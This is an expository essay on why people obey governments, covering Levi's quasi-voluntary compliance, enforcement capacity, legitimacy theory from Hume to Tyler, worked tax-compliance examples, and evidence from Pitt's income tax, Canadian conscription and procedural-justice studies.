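# Quasi-Voluntary Compliance and Enforcement Capacity as Foundations of Political Order

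## Why a few enforcers seem to govern many people

Many people willingly pay taxes and obey other burdensome laws as long as they trust the government to keep its bargains and expect others to comply, and they know that the state punishes those who refuse. The political scientist Margaret Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance. Enforcement capacity is the number of violations a state can detect and punish in a given period. Scholars disagree about how much obedience depends on willingness and how much on enforcement. The question matters most for a government that has lost its people's goodwill and hopes to keep governing without it.

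Compliance means doing what a law or ruler demands, whatever the motive. A driver who stops at a red light complies whether the reason is conscience or a camera. Deterrence is the part of compliance that results from the expected punishment for disobeying. Social scientists use "legitimacy" to mean the belief among the governed that a ruler or rule has a right to be obeyed, whether or not that belief is justified.

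Enforcers are few almost everywhere. On 31 March 2026, England and Wales had 236 full-time-equivalent police officers for every 100,000 residents, or one for about 424 people, according to the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026). The rate ranged from 152 in Lincolnshire to 347 in London's Metropolitan Police. Far fewer are on duty at any moment. An officer works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so on average only about 56 officers per 100,000 residents can be on duty at once, or roughly one for every 1,800 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

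India had 155 police per 100,000 people in January 2024, and the state of Bihar had only 80, according to *DfG Analysis 2026 27 Home Affairs*, a review of the home ministry's budget by the research institute PRS. The United States had about 770,000 sworn officers in 2024, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* (2021, updated May 2026). That is about 226 per 100,000 people in a population of about 340 million.

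Tax inspectors are scarcer still. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Compliance presence*. It processed almost 162.8 million individual income tax returns that same year. Even if all the audits had been of individuals, there would have been only about three for every thousand returns.

### Force and opinion

Around 1550, while a law student, Étienne de La Boétie asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* how whole nations could put up with a tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". He allowed that two men, or ten, might well fear one, but argued that cowardice cannot explain why a million men fail to defend themselves against one. French Protestants printed the tract in the 1570s, after his death, to stir up rebellion.

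La Boétie thought that a tyranny rests on a chain of people who profit from it, rather than on weapons. He considered guards and halberds mostly for show, and wrote that more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than had escaped danger with their help. In his account, five or six men have the tyrant's ear. Six hundred profit under those six, six thousand hold provinces and finances under the six hundred, and below them a hundred thousand and even millions have some small stake in the arrangement.

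La Boétie began with one man against a million but concluded that almost as many people gain from tyranny as would prefer liberty. If he was right about this chain of beneficiaries, the tyrant was never alone, and a count of his enforcers should include many clerks and tax farmers. These people need not believe that the tyrant has any right to rule, because they serve him for the money.

Hume generalized the observation in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". Opinion of interest, in his terms, is the sense that government is useful and that the present one is as good as any other that could easily be had. Opinion of right is a belief about who is entitled to power and to property, and he thought that long-established governments become entitled to power simply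 by being old. Hume accepted that fear, affection and the hope of reward can strengthen a government, but denied that any of them could found one. He reasoned that a tyrant can physically overpower few people by himself, so those who fear him really fear the people who will carry out his orders, whose own obedience must also be explained.

One detail of Hume's essay makes its conclusion weaker than it first looks. Hume conceded that a sultan of Egypt might drive his "harmless subjects" like animals, against their will, provided that he led his mamluks, the slave soldiers who kept him in power, by their opinion. On this reading, a ruler needs the good opinion of only the armed men, which is a much weaker claim than that government rests on the consent of the governed.

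Hume also wrote that a tyrant's power beyond his own physical reach depends on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". Those presumptions can be wrong. Every mamluk might detest the sultan and still obey, because each presumes that the rest are loyal and would kill him if he didn't. The government would then depend on opinion, as Hume said, even though nobody in the palace thought the sultan had any right to rule. Hume's "opinion" includes both beliefs about who has the right to rule and guesses about what other people will do, but only the beliefs about right constitute legitimacy.

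Max Weber's 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* treated both force and belief as essential to the state. He defined the state as the human community that, within a given territory, successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". He considered force the means specific to the state, though not its normal or only one. Gangs also use violence, but the state successfully claims to be the only source of the right to use it.

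He then gave three grounds on which people accept such a claim: tradition, a leader's personal charisma, and legality, meaning the belief that rules are valid because someone enacted them properly. He added that fear of the ruler's revenge and hope of reward are also powerful motives for obedience, and that people obey out of many other interests too. Someone who sees only that people obey therefore cannot tell why they do.

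"The Autonomous Power of the State" (1984), by the sociologist Michael Mann, distinguishes two kinds of power that help explain what a small number of officials can do. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A Roman emperor had enough despotic power to have a senator killed on a whim, but he could not find out what a farmer in Gaul had earned last year, let alone take a fifth of it before the farmer saw the money. Modern democracies do this every month through payrolls, though their leaders cannot lawfully order killings at will. Enforcement capacity is mainly a form of infrastructural power, and it depends on records, communications and the help of employers and banks as well as on the number of officers.

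### The argument from numbers

With these terms in place, the inference that many people draw from the scarcity of police can be put as follows.

1. Enforcers are few in proportion to the population.
2. So few enforcers could not compel a population that was mostly unwilling.
3. Most people comply most of the time.
4. Therefore most people comply willingly, and a count of enforcers understates what sustains order.

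The scarcity of enforcers is the easiest of these claims to accept, although the count depends on who is included. The Home Office total for England and Wales is 234,441 with police staff and community support officers included, about 60 per cent more than the officers alone. Counting soldiers, prison staff and private guards would raise the total further, but no plausible addition would make enforcers a majority of the population.

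Most people comply with the law, but much of this compliance is weak evidence of a government's standing because they would behave the same way without the law. Most people have no wish to murder anyone, and they would drive on the same side of the road as everybody else even if no law told them to. Compliance with demands that people would rather escape, above all taxes and military service, is better evidence.

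The weak point is the claim that so few enforcers could not compel an unwilling population. The claim is correct if compelling means standing over each person, but hardly any government works like that. A small number of enforcers might get unwilling people to obey in at least four ways.

Deterrence is the most familiar explanation. Suppose that breaking a rule is worth £100 to the violator and the fine is £1,000. Breaking the rule then loses money on average whenever the chance of punishment is above one in ten. Suppose also that the local police can handle ten cases a year and that fifty people in the town are tempted. Even if all fifty offended, each would face a one in five chance of punishment, so nobody offends and the police have nothing to do. A visitor would see idle officers and perfect obedience, and might conclude that the townspeople respected the law. If five hundred people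 are tempted and all of them offend, the risk to each falls to one in fifty and offending is worthwhile. But someone who expects to be the only offender faces certain punishment, so order may still hold as long as everyone expects the others to obey.

Deterrence therefore depends on the number of enforcers per violation, which can change much more than the number per head. The United States had 30.3 police officers for every 1,000 serious crimes in 1980 and 107 in 2024, according to the Council on Criminal Justice. The number of officers nearly doubled and serious crime fell by almost half, but the population also grew, so officers per head rose by only about a quarter. Enforcement also misses far more violations in reality than in the imaginary town. American victims reported only 31 per cent of property crimes and 48 per cent of violent crimes to the police in 2024. A thief whose victim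 never calls the police runs very little risk, so it is hard to believe that fear of arrest alone keeps most people from stealing. These figures also show how much the police rely on the public to report crime, which means that some of the deterrence attributed to a few officers depends on a great many cooperative witnesses.

A small tax agency can also collect from many people without relying on their willingness to pay. An employee whose employer deducts income tax from each payslip complies without deciding anything, and may resent the tax. For money that nobody deducts in advance, the agency can use third-party reporting, the information on a taxpayer that employers, banks or others send to it. The IRS matches these reports against tax returns by computer, and in fiscal 2025 its two main matching programs closed about 1.58 million cases, more than three times the number of audits. The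 agency also lost about 36 per cent of its examination and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and January 2026, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*, while total revenue reached a record $5.3 trillion. Automatic collection would produce the same result, and a year or so is too short a time for taxpayers to learn that there are fewer inspectors, so the record revenue doesn't prove that Americans pay willingly.

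Habit may also explain much of this compliance. La Boétie wrote that people at first submit because force compels them, but that those who come after them "obey without regret" and take the condition they were born into as natural. It is not clear whether such obedience is willing, since someone who has never thought of disobeying is not being held back by force but has not judged that the ruler deserves obedience either. In practice habit shades into legitimacy because, as Hume saw, people tend to treat whatever is old as rightful. The difference is likely to show when a government demands something new. People have no habit of paying a tax that nobody has paid before, but they might well accept it if they believe the government has a right to tax.

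The remaining explanation is the fear of acting alone. Each subject faces the guards as one person and has to guess whether anyone else will come. La Boétie missed this when he pictured a million men against a single tyrant. If everyone in a country would join a revolt of a hundred thousand but no one would join a revolt of ten, the country can stay quiet for decades and look contented from outside, even though almost nobody wants its government.

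All four explanations predict few enforcers and widespread obedience, so this pattern, which the argument from numbers treats as evidence of willingness, cannot show which explanation is right. It does support the narrower claim that direct physical compulsion does not secure most day-to-day compliance, and that a count of enforcers therefore understates what sustains order. Other evidence is needed to determine whether the rest depends on willingness, fear, payroll software or habit.

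### Two different questions

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together what share of compliance is willing today and what would remain if the willingness vanished. A little algebra keeps them apart. Let *w* be the share of people who comply willingly, and let *d* be the share of the others who comply anyway, because of deterrence, deduction at source or anything else. Total compliance is then

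*C* = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *d*.

Suppose that 80 per cent of people are willing to comply and that half of the rest comply anyway, so compliance is 90 per cent. If everyone became unwilling but *d*, the share of unwilling people who comply anyway, stayed at one half, compliance would fall to 50 per cent. That is a drop of only 40 percentage points, even though 80 per cent of people changed their minds, because many of the formerly willing could be deterred.

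But *d* is unlikely to stay where it was. The violators have gone from 10 per cent of the population to 50 per cent, so the same officers now have five times as many cases. Witnesses who used to call the police may stop calling, and employers may stop sending in reports. Each of these changes lowers *d*, which produces more violators, which lowers *d* again. How far *d* and compliance fall depends on the kind of law and how it is enforced. Automatic deduction might survive a collapse of goodwill for some time, but conscription might not. A perfect survey of people's present motives would reveal *w* but not how far *d* and compliance would fall.

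The calculation above assumes that the enforcers keep turning up for work, like Hume's mamluks. If police officers and soldiers share the general disaffection, capacity shrinks just when the government needs more of it. Until recently no ruler could avoid this risk, because enforcement needed many people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states and economies have served human interests tolerably well largely because they could not function without human participation, and that AI may end this dependence. A ruler with automated enforcers would not need to lead them by opinion, but he would still need the loyalty of whoever built and repaired them, for as long as people did that work.

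## Levi's theory of quasi-voluntary compliance

Levi argues that willingness and enforcement, which the formula above separates, are connected because many people are willing to pay only if the state makes others pay as well. She developed the argument in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a history of taxation with chapters on Republican Rome, medieval and Renaissance France and England, eighteenth-century Britain and modern Australia.

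### Why a greedy ruler bargains

In Levi's theory of predatory rule, rulers take as much revenue as their bargaining power, transaction costs and discount rate allow. A king has little bargaining power over merchants who can sail to another port, so he must offer them something in return for their money. Transaction costs are what a ruler spends on finding out what people earn, negotiating with them and catching those who cheat. The discount rate is how much he prefers revenue now to revenue later, which depends largely on how long he expects to rule.

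Suppose a ruler can either take 50 every year or seize 100 this year and collect only 20 a year afterward, because frightened subjects will hide so much. Over two years, seizure brings in 120 and restraint 100, but over three years, seizure brings in 140 and restraint 150. A greedy ruler will therefore plunder if he expects to fall within two years, but not if he expects to last for three.

The patient ruler has good reason to want taxpayers who fill in the form willingly, because this is cheaper than having officials find, assess and pursue them. A 2004 book on American tax administration from Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes the income tax as dependent on the "admittedly grudging willingness" of many taxpayers to obey the law. If most of them stopped, it argues, no feasible enforcement short of police-state tactics would keep compliance at its current level. In *The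 Democratization of Compliance*, the closing chapter of her later book on conscription, Levi likewise considers government by consent cheaper and less dangerous than government by coercion.

None of this establishes how much it costs a ruler to coerce taxpayers, and that cost can change. If Levi's predatory ruler could see every income and deduct the tax himself at almost no cost, taxpayers' trust would save him very little, and he would have less reason to bargain with them.

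### What the term means

Levi describes paying taxes as voluntary "because taxpayers choose to pay", a phrase *Citizen Compliance* quotes from her book. She calls it only quasi-voluntary because the state coerces those it catches not paying.

Quasi-voluntary compliance depends on a person's confidence that the state will punish other people who don't comply, whereas ordinary deterrence depends on her fear of being punished herself. A shopkeeper who knows that no inspector will ever visit her will stop paying taxes if fear was her only reason to pay, but will keep paying if her reason is that inspectors visit her competitors. Levi (1996) describes this motive in *A State of Trust*: "Those who choose not to be free riders are eager not to become suckers." Free riders enjoy what other people's taxes pay for without contributing.

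In the same paper Levi argued that citizens trust a government that makes credible commitments, follows fair procedures and trusts them in return. She listed coercion of the noncompliant among the signs of fairness, along with impartial courts, rules that apply to everyone and a say for citizens in making policy. On this view, enforcing tax law against evaders also encourages other citizens to comply, because it gives them a reason to trust the government.

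The definition leaves out tax that employers deduct from wages, because the employee does not choose to pay it. The concept fits the self-employed, landlords and others who have to report income that no one else reports.

### Pitt's income tax

One of Levi's cases is the income tax that the British prime minister William Pitt the Younger introduced in 1799. Britain had been at war with revolutionary France since 1793, and Pitt had already tried heavier borrowing, higher indirect taxes and a tax on inheritances, which did not raise enough. The new tax took 10 per cent of annual incomes over £200 and a graduated share of those between £60 and £200, according to the UK Parliament's history of the period. Taxpayers had to tell officials what they earned, which many considered an outrage.

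Levi argues that a parliament of property owners agreed to this partly because Britain had by then developed a bureaucracy. Competent and fairly honest officials give people a reason to expect that their money will reach the treasury and that their neighbours will pay too. The UK Parliament account supports her. Pitt had spent the 1780s rooting out revenue fraud and cutting administrative costs, which helped him win support for some potentially unpopular taxes, and annual revenue rose from £12.7 million in 1783 to £18.6 million in 1792.

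The end of the tax also looks like the end of a bargain. Pitt had presented it as an emergency measure. Law & Liberty's *Reforming a Fiscal Revolution* recounts that the government wanted to keep the tax after the war, but the Commons rejected it by 37 votes barely a year after the final victory over Napoleon.

But agreeing to a tax in Parliament is different from paying it. *The Failure of the First Income Tax* argues that objections were so strong that the government settled for a tax that allowed evasion, and that merchants used their influence in Parliament to win further concessions. Some of them may have consented to the tax because they did not expect to pay much of it. This is evidence of their bargaining power and so supports Levi's theory of predatory rule, but it is poor evidence of willing payment. When Henry Addington revived the tax in 1803, after a short peace, he arranged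 for part of it to be collected at source, before the income reached its owner. This remedy for evasion did not depend on taxpayers becoming more willing to pay.

### One hundred taxpayers

A little coercion can greatly change how many people pay their taxes. In a hypothetical group of 100 taxpayers, 20 always pay. Another 60 are conditional cooperators, who pay if they expect at least 85 of the 100, including themselves, to pay. The last 20 pay only under threat.

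Suppose the tax office can reach 10 of the last group. Then the 20 pay, the 10 pay because they must, and the 60 also pay if they expect this. That makes 90 payers, which is above the 85 that the 60 insist on, so nobody who pays willingly has cause to regret it. If the tax office closes, the 10 stop paying, which leaves 80 payers. That is too few for the 60, so they stop too, and only the original 20 still pay.

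Before the closure, 70 of the town's 90 payments depended on enforcement, although the state coerced only one payer in nine. An observer who saw this coercion might have concluded that enforcement accounted for about 11 per cent of the revenue. In the formula from the previous section, *w* is again 80 per cent and *d* is one half. If *d* falls to zero and *w* stays the same, compliance falls to 80 per cent, but in Levi's theory *w* falls as well, and compliance ends at 20 per cent.

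Coercing five people would have been enough, since it would have brought the total to 85. Recovery is much harder. If people expect only as many to pay this year as last year, none of the 60 will pay willingly until the state gets 85 people to pay, which means coercing 65 at once. Reopening the old office would add only 10 payers, for a total of 30. The same office with the same staff can thus have 90 payers or 30, depending on what the taxpayers expect of one another.

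This outcome depends on the numbers chosen. If 30 of the 60 were willing to pay as long as at least 40 people paid in total, closing the office would reduce the number of payers to 50 rather than 20. In a population with many different thresholds, payers might drop out only a few at a time.

Levi's Australian case resembles the collapse and repair of compliance in the example. According to the Australian Institute of Criminology (2020), tax avoidance schemes were not widespread in Australia until the late 1960s and early 1970s, and their later growth was due to very restrictive interpretation of tax law. Estimates of the annual revenue loss eventually ranged from 3 billion to over 10 billion Australian dollars. In Levi's account, evidence of evasion undermined compliance among other taxpayers and provoked tax revolts. Prime Minister Robert Hawke responded by renegotiating tax policy with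 citizens at what she calls a small constitutional convention. Like the repair in the example, this was an attempt to change what the 60 expected of everyone else, which takes far fewer resources than coercing 65 people.

The Australian story has a simpler explanation, however. If the courts make avoidance safe, people who care only about money will take it up as soon as they hear of it from those already doing it. Avoidance would then spread from one taxpayer to the next even if nobody minded being a sucker.

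Scholz (2003), in *Contractual Compliance and the Federal Income Tax System*, applies Levi's idea to the United States. He argues that if citizens pay tax only while the government and other taxpayers meet their obligations, they can restrain a government by withholding money as well as votes. He asks readers to compare the effect on a government if 10 per cent of voters stayed at home with the effect if the same people stopped paying tax. He concedes that treating citizens as parties to a contract looks implausible for Americans who pay little attention to what their government does.

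### Conditional cooperators in the laboratory

Economists have used public-goods experiments to look for people like the 60. In a common version, four players receive 20 tokens each and privately decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each player then receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot. Contributing a token therefore costs the giver 0.6 tokens but leaves the group 0.6 tokens better off. If everyone contributes everything, each player finishes with 32 tokens instead of 20. But each player would earn more by keeping her own tokens, whatever the others did.

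In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked players how much they would contribute for each amount the rest of the group might give. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and about a third were free riders, as Yuval Feldman (2025) reports in *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?*, a chapter of his book *Can the Public Be Trusted?* In other experiments, the share of conditional cooperators has ranged from 25 to 62 per cent.

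These results suggest that 60 is a plausible but slightly high number of conditional cooperators, and that the example has too few free riders. Suppose instead that 50 taxpayers are conditional cooperators with the same threshold of 85, 33 pay only under threat, and 17 always pay, which is a generous estimate. The state then has to coerce at least 18 people instead of five, so coercion is less rare, though most payments still depend on it.

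A laboratory game has no government, so it can test only the half of Levi's theory that concerns other taxpayers. Feldman also warns that some apparent conditional cooperation may be confusion about the rules or a general tendency to follow others. Players in these games get accurate information about what the others give, whereas taxpayers have to guess. Feldman adds that people who overestimate wrongdoing may stop cooperating even though most others are still honest. A well-publicised prosecution could therefore backfire, because it shows taxpayers that the state catches cheats but may also make them think that many people cheat.

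### Conscription in Canada

Military service is a harder test of the theory than taxation, because no personal benefit to a recruit would be worth dying for. In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism*, Levi (1997) argued that citizens of democracies still comply with such demands far more than coercion can explain. She called their willingness contingent consent, because it depends on whether they think the government and their fellow citizens are treating them fairly. Unlike quasi-voluntary compliance, which concerns legal duties, contingent consent also covers requests that people may lawfully refuse, such as a call for volunteers.

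Canada makes a useful comparison because English and French speakers faced the same government and the same wars. Anglophones volunteered in large numbers in both world wars, while Francophones volunteered far less. Levi (2022) writes in *Trustworthy Government* that Francophones volunteered "almost not at all", which is too strong. Tens of thousands of French Canadians fought overseas in the First World War, as Alexander (2025) notes in *A House Divided*, though some of them may have been conscripts. Still, the gap was wide enough to cause a national crisis when the government announced conscription in May 1917.

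Levi attributes the gap in volunteering to French Canadians' well-founded distrust of the federal government. In their view, it had broken its promises of bilingual education and was breaking a constitutional understanding that it would consider conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada. They also expected to receive orders in English, which not all of them understood. Poverty does not explain the gap, because military sociologists expect poor young men to volunteer more readily than rich ones, even when their country discriminates against them. *Giving and Refusing Consent* cites black Americans in Vietnam and the Irish in the nineteenth-century British army as examples of this pattern, which French Canadians did not follow.

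The army gave them grounds for this. Its policy was to use only English, and the militia minister, Sam Hughes, refused to appoint a senior French-Canadian officer to command the troops, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war. Francophone draft evasion and desertion then infuriated anglophones, who thought that French Canadians were not doing their share. One would expect conditional cooperators to react this way to free riders, although people who simply disliked French Canadians would have said the same.

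Many of the English-speaking volunteers had parents and brothers in Britain, which gave them another motive to enlist and is a problem for Levi's argument. About 500,000 men had enlisted by late 1917, and roughly half of them were born in Britain, according to 1914-1918-online. British immigrants were only 12 per cent of Canada's population, so per head they enlisted about seven times as often as everyone else. Adjusting for age and sex would narrow the gap, since immigrants were probably more likely to be young men, but would hardly eliminate it. By 1917 recruiters were finding it harder to get volunteers from the rest of the population, as Legion Magazine notes, and imperial appeals had little effect on English Canadians whose families had long been in Canada.

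Comparing French speakers with these long-settled English speakers would be fairer and would probably show a smaller difference. Occupation also mattered. *Une Loi Extraordinaire*, a study of French-speaking Acadians in New Brunswick, attributes their opposition to conscription to where they lived and what work they did rather than to ethnicity, though it adds that unjust accusations of shirking by English speakers strengthened the opposition. Fairness therefore plausibly influenced how Canadians responded to conscription, but it is hard to tell how much, because the people with the most grievances against Ottawa also had the weakest ties to Britain.

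### Trust without legitimacy

In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) separated two beliefs that her earlier work had tended to treat as one. People consider a government trustworthy if it keeps its promises, acts fairly and delivers services. They consider it legitimate if they also accept its justification for holding power and for its policies. She then distinguished three conditions under which a person might perform the same act of compliance, which match the three groups of taxpayers in the example fairly well.

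| What the person believes about the government | When she complies | Nearest group among the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| It is untrustworthy and illegitimate | Only if the state coerces her | The 20 who pay under threat |
| It is trustworthy | If she believes that the state will make free riders comply | The 60 conditional cooperators |
| It is trustworthy and legitimate | Without coercion, and without assurance that others will comply | The 20 who always pay |

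Quasi-voluntary compliance is the middle case, so it does not require legitimacy. Residents of an occupied city might think the occupier has no right to be there and still pay their water bills with little complaint, if the water runs, the charges are fair and their neighbours pay too. Levi doubts that this exchange would hold without assurance that the neighbours are paying.

Her wording sometimes blurs the distinction. In the same chapter she describes quasi-voluntary compliance as arising from confidence in the government together with "a sense of obligation", which sounds much like legitimacy. The two can be reconciled if the obligation is to other taxpayers. Someone can feel bound to do her part in an arrangement that benefits her, as long as others do theirs, without thinking that those who run it have any right to command her.

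The scheme also leaves out the free riders on whom the middle case depends. Some people trust the government completely and would still rather keep their money, so their beliefs about the government don't explain why they need coercing. The scheme also has no place for a government that people consider legitimate but untrustworthy. A devout subject, for example, might obey a king who doesn't keep his promises. Levi regards trustworthiness as necessary for legitimacy in a democracy, but she allows that monarchies and theocracies may have a claim to legitimacy while providing very little.

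If the scheme is roughly right, a government can lose its legitimacy unnoticed, because the tax records would show no sign of the change until enforcement failed. Suppose the 20 who always pay stop believing in the government's right to rule but still think it trustworthy, and become conditional cooperators like the 60. With the tax office open, 90 people pay, as before. If the office closes, the total drops to 80, then all the conditional cooperators withdraw and nobody pays.

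### How voluntary is it?

American officials also call the income tax voluntary, but in a much weaker sense. *What Does Voluntary Tax Compliance Mean?*, an essay that sets out the government's perspective, explains that taxpayers obey the law without direct compulsion from the IRS. This would include a man who files an honest return because he is terrified of prison, though Levi would not count him and nobody would ordinarily call his payment voluntary.

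Feldman doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between voluntary and coerced compliance. He points out that people usually have several motives, so a researcher cannot isolate the one that moved them, and that their own sense of having chosen freely is an unreliable guide. Someone who pays out of guilt may not feel free, even though no one is forcing her to pay. Someone who pays to protect her reputation is responding to pressure from her neighbours rather than from the state. Even where the state does the punishing, Feldman finds no agreed level of expected punishment at which a choice stops being voluntary. A passenger who cannot get through the station barrier without a ticket has plainly not chosen to pay, but it is much less clear whether a passenger has chosen to pay when she buys a ticket on a tram that inspectors occasionally board.

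Levi's concept avoids some of this, because it depends less on how people feel than on what would make them stop paying. A researcher can keep a taxpayer's chance of an audit fixed, change what she believes about other people's payments, and see whether she pays less, as some tax experiments try to do. But outside an experiment, her chance of an audit and her beliefs about others usually change together, since a state that relaxes enforcement relaxes it for everyone. Levi calls the difficulty of varying the conditions in her scheme "overwhelming". The shopkeeper may be both afraid of an audit and content to pay as long as her competitors do. If either motive would be enough, she will keep paying when one is removed, and her tax record will not show which motives she had.

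## Legitimacy as a reason to obey

Someone who believes the state has a right to tax her has a reason to pay that does not depend on inspectors or on what her neighbours do. Since the 1980s, psychologists and criminologists have tried to measure how strongly such beliefs affect behaviour, mostly by studying how people respond to the police.

### What legitimacy is not

A person may pay a tax bill for reasons other than a belief that the government is entitled to the money. She may trust the tax office to work out the right sum and pass it on to the treasury. She may approve of the government and be glad to fund it. She may also pay from habit, or because she has given up hope that resisting would change anything.

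Approval is perhaps the easiest to tell apart from legitimacy. A voter whose party has lost an election may dislike everything the new prime minister proposes and still accept that he won and that his tax bills are therefore valid. Resignation is harder to distinguish because it can look like consent from outside. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that a regime can survive without legitimacy if people see no preferable alternative.

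Good public services are not enough to make a government legitimate. Levi writes that legitimacy based only on services and some basic security is extremely limited and arguably "not legitimacy at all". Services do not even reliably produce trust. In research she cites, badly served rural populations often trust their governments more than people who receive fairly decent services, apparently because they expect less.

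*The Legitimation of Power* (Beetham 1991) argues that power is legitimate when it meets three conditions. Rulers must acquire and use it according to established rules. Rulers and subjects must share beliefs that justify those rules. Subjects must show their consent, for instance by voting or swearing allegiance. A general who seizes power in a coup fails the first condition. South Africa's apartheid governments mostly followed their own rules but failed the second condition, because most South Africans did not share the beliefs behind those rules.

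Beetham proposed these conditions because he thought Weber's influence on the subject had been an "almost unqualified disaster". Weber treated power as legitimate when the people involved believe it is. Beetham objected that this view can turn legitimacy into a matter of public relations. It would imply that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because they presented themselves badly, rather than because anything was wrong with them.

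Beetham has a point about where beliefs in legitimacy come from. But a belief based on propaganda can still lead people to obey while they hold it, so anyone who wants to explain obedience has to measure beliefs. His conditions are useful for guessing which beliefs will last, and for judging governments whose subjects are too frightened to answer a pollster honestly.

### Fair treatment and the Chicago study

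The American psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people accept an authority as legitimate mainly because of how it treats them. In his theory of procedural justice, people judge police officers and courts by whether they listen, apply the rules neutrally and show respect, and they care about this more than about whether a decision goes their way. Fair treatment persuades them that they ought to obey, so they keep the law even when nobody is watching. A driver who gets a ticket from an officer who listened to her excuse should therefore drive more lawfully afterwards than one who got the same ticket from an officer who insulted her.

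Tyler tested the theory in Chicago for his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents in the spring of 1984 and talked to each for about 25 minutes, according to Hamilton's *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991). A year later they interviewed 804 of them again. Interviewing the same people twice let Tyler see whether an encounter with the police or courts had changed their views, although only 291 of the 804 had been in an encounter where they had something at stake.

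Tyler asked people whether they drove drunk, sped, parked illegally, littered or took inexpensive items from shops. He also asked whether they thought these acts were wrong, whether other people would disapprove, and how likely the authorities were to catch and punish them. He measured legitimacy by whether they felt they ought to obey the law. *Understanding the Force of Law* (Tyler, 2016) presents the Chicago results alongside those from a national sample of Americans in 2012.

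| What the person believes | Link with compliance, Chicago | Link with compliance, United States, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| The act is morally wrong | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| She ought to obey the law | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Other people would disapprove | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| The authorities would catch and punish her | 0.02 | 0.00 |

These figures are standardised regression coefficients. The 0.11 means that if two people differ by one standard deviation in how strongly they feel obliged to obey the law, and are alike in the other three beliefs, their reported compliance differs on average by 0.11 standard deviations. Felt obligation predicted compliance more than five times as strongly as expected punishment, whose coefficient was too small to distinguish from zero, but only a third as strongly as moral disapproval of the act. With a coefficient of 0.11, felt obligation by itself accounted for little more than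 1 per cent of the variation in reported compliance.

Everyone in the Chicago sample lived under the same police and courts, so the coefficient for punishment compares people who thought the risk somewhat higher with people who thought it somewhat lower. It can't show what any of them would have done with no risk at all, so it isn't evidence that the city could have done without police. Tyler remarks that few people light a joint in front of a police officer, and he accepts that coercion has more influence when the authorities spend enough on surveillance and punishment.

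Towfigh (2019), in *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, reports two experiments, with 84 and 412 participants, in which the risk of detection and the size of the fine did predict obedience, as did legitimacy and self-control. The Chicago respondents were also reporting their own offences. Those who like to appear law-abiding may have played down their speeding and professed a duty to obey, which would create a correlation even if the sense of duty had no effect on their driving.

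Hamilton admired the study but warned that its statistical models were theories that fitted the data, and that others might fit equally well. She also suspected the findings might hold only in stable and prosperous democracies. Fair procedures can persuade disappointed citizens to tolerate a government for longer, but probably not if those citizens are going hungry.

### Who accepts the state's right to tax

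*Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) applies the theory to poorer countries, using interviews that the Afrobarometer survey project carried out in 2005 with 23,151 people in 18 African countries. Interviewers asked whether people agreed that the tax department always has the right to make people pay taxes, and asked similar questions about the police and courts. In the paper's model, an average respondent had a 74 per cent chance of accepting the authority of the tax department, 78 per cent for the courts and 82 per cent for the police.

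Belief in the government's competence made the most difference to whether people accepted its authority. People who thought officials honest and expected the state to enforce the law were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept it than people who thought the opposite. Belief that the government treats citizens and ethnic groups fairly added about 8 points, and having had enough to eat over the past year, a proxy for the government's performance, added about 2.

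The comparison is not quite fair. The competence measure combined answers to several questions, so the 17-point difference is between people who gave the best answers to all of them and people who gave the worst. Hunger is a crude measure of how well a government provides services, so the 2-point difference does not show that services hardly matter.

The competence result fits well with Levi's theory. In Chicago, people's own chance of punishment had almost no bearing on their behaviour, but in Africa, people who expected the state to punish lawbreakers, including powerful ones, were more willing to grant that it had a right to rule. Both findings make sense if people care more about whether others get away with crimes than about whether they would themselves. Another, simpler explanation is that people who like their government speak well of it whatever they are asked.

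Levi and colleagues treated agreement with these statements as a sign of willingness to obey, but had no data on whether anyone paid their taxes. A trader can sincerely accept that the tax department has a right to tax him and still hide half his takings.

Case studies provide evidence about behaviour. The Chinese state recorded more than 14,000 instances of tax resistance between 1987 and 1991. In 1993, villagers in Renshou County, Sichuan, rebelled after officials kept collecting illegal road levies despite repeated warnings from the central government. The villagers pressed their demands through legal channels and in the regime's own language, which suggests that they objected to unlawful levies rather than to the state's right to tax. In Beetham's terms, the county officials had broken the established rules. But people in China also resisted taxes because collectors used brutal methods,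 so it is hard to say how much the illegality mattered.

### Does fair treatment make people obey?

People who think the police are fair tend to regard them as legitimate and to report breaking fewer laws. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that nobody has shown that fair treatment causes either the belief in legitimacy or the compliance. The causation could run the other way. Someone who already respects the police may excuse an officer's rudeness, and someone who steals cars may think the police are unfair because of his repeated arrests.

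Nagin and Telep's deeper objection is that people form their views of the law over a lifetime, from their families, communities and history, so a few encounters with officers are unlikely to change them much. They also doubt that fairer policing would reduce theft and violence, because laws against these have long had a legitimacy that does not depend on the police. They still favour fair treatment because they consider it valuable in itself.

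If this account of how people judge legitimacy is right, a government that begins to mistreat its citizens may keep its legitimacy for years. It would also rebuild lost legitimacy very slowly.

*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2019) pools 64 studies covering 95 samples. The average correlation was 0.47 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, 0.14 between legitimacy and compliance, and 0.10 between fairness and compliance.

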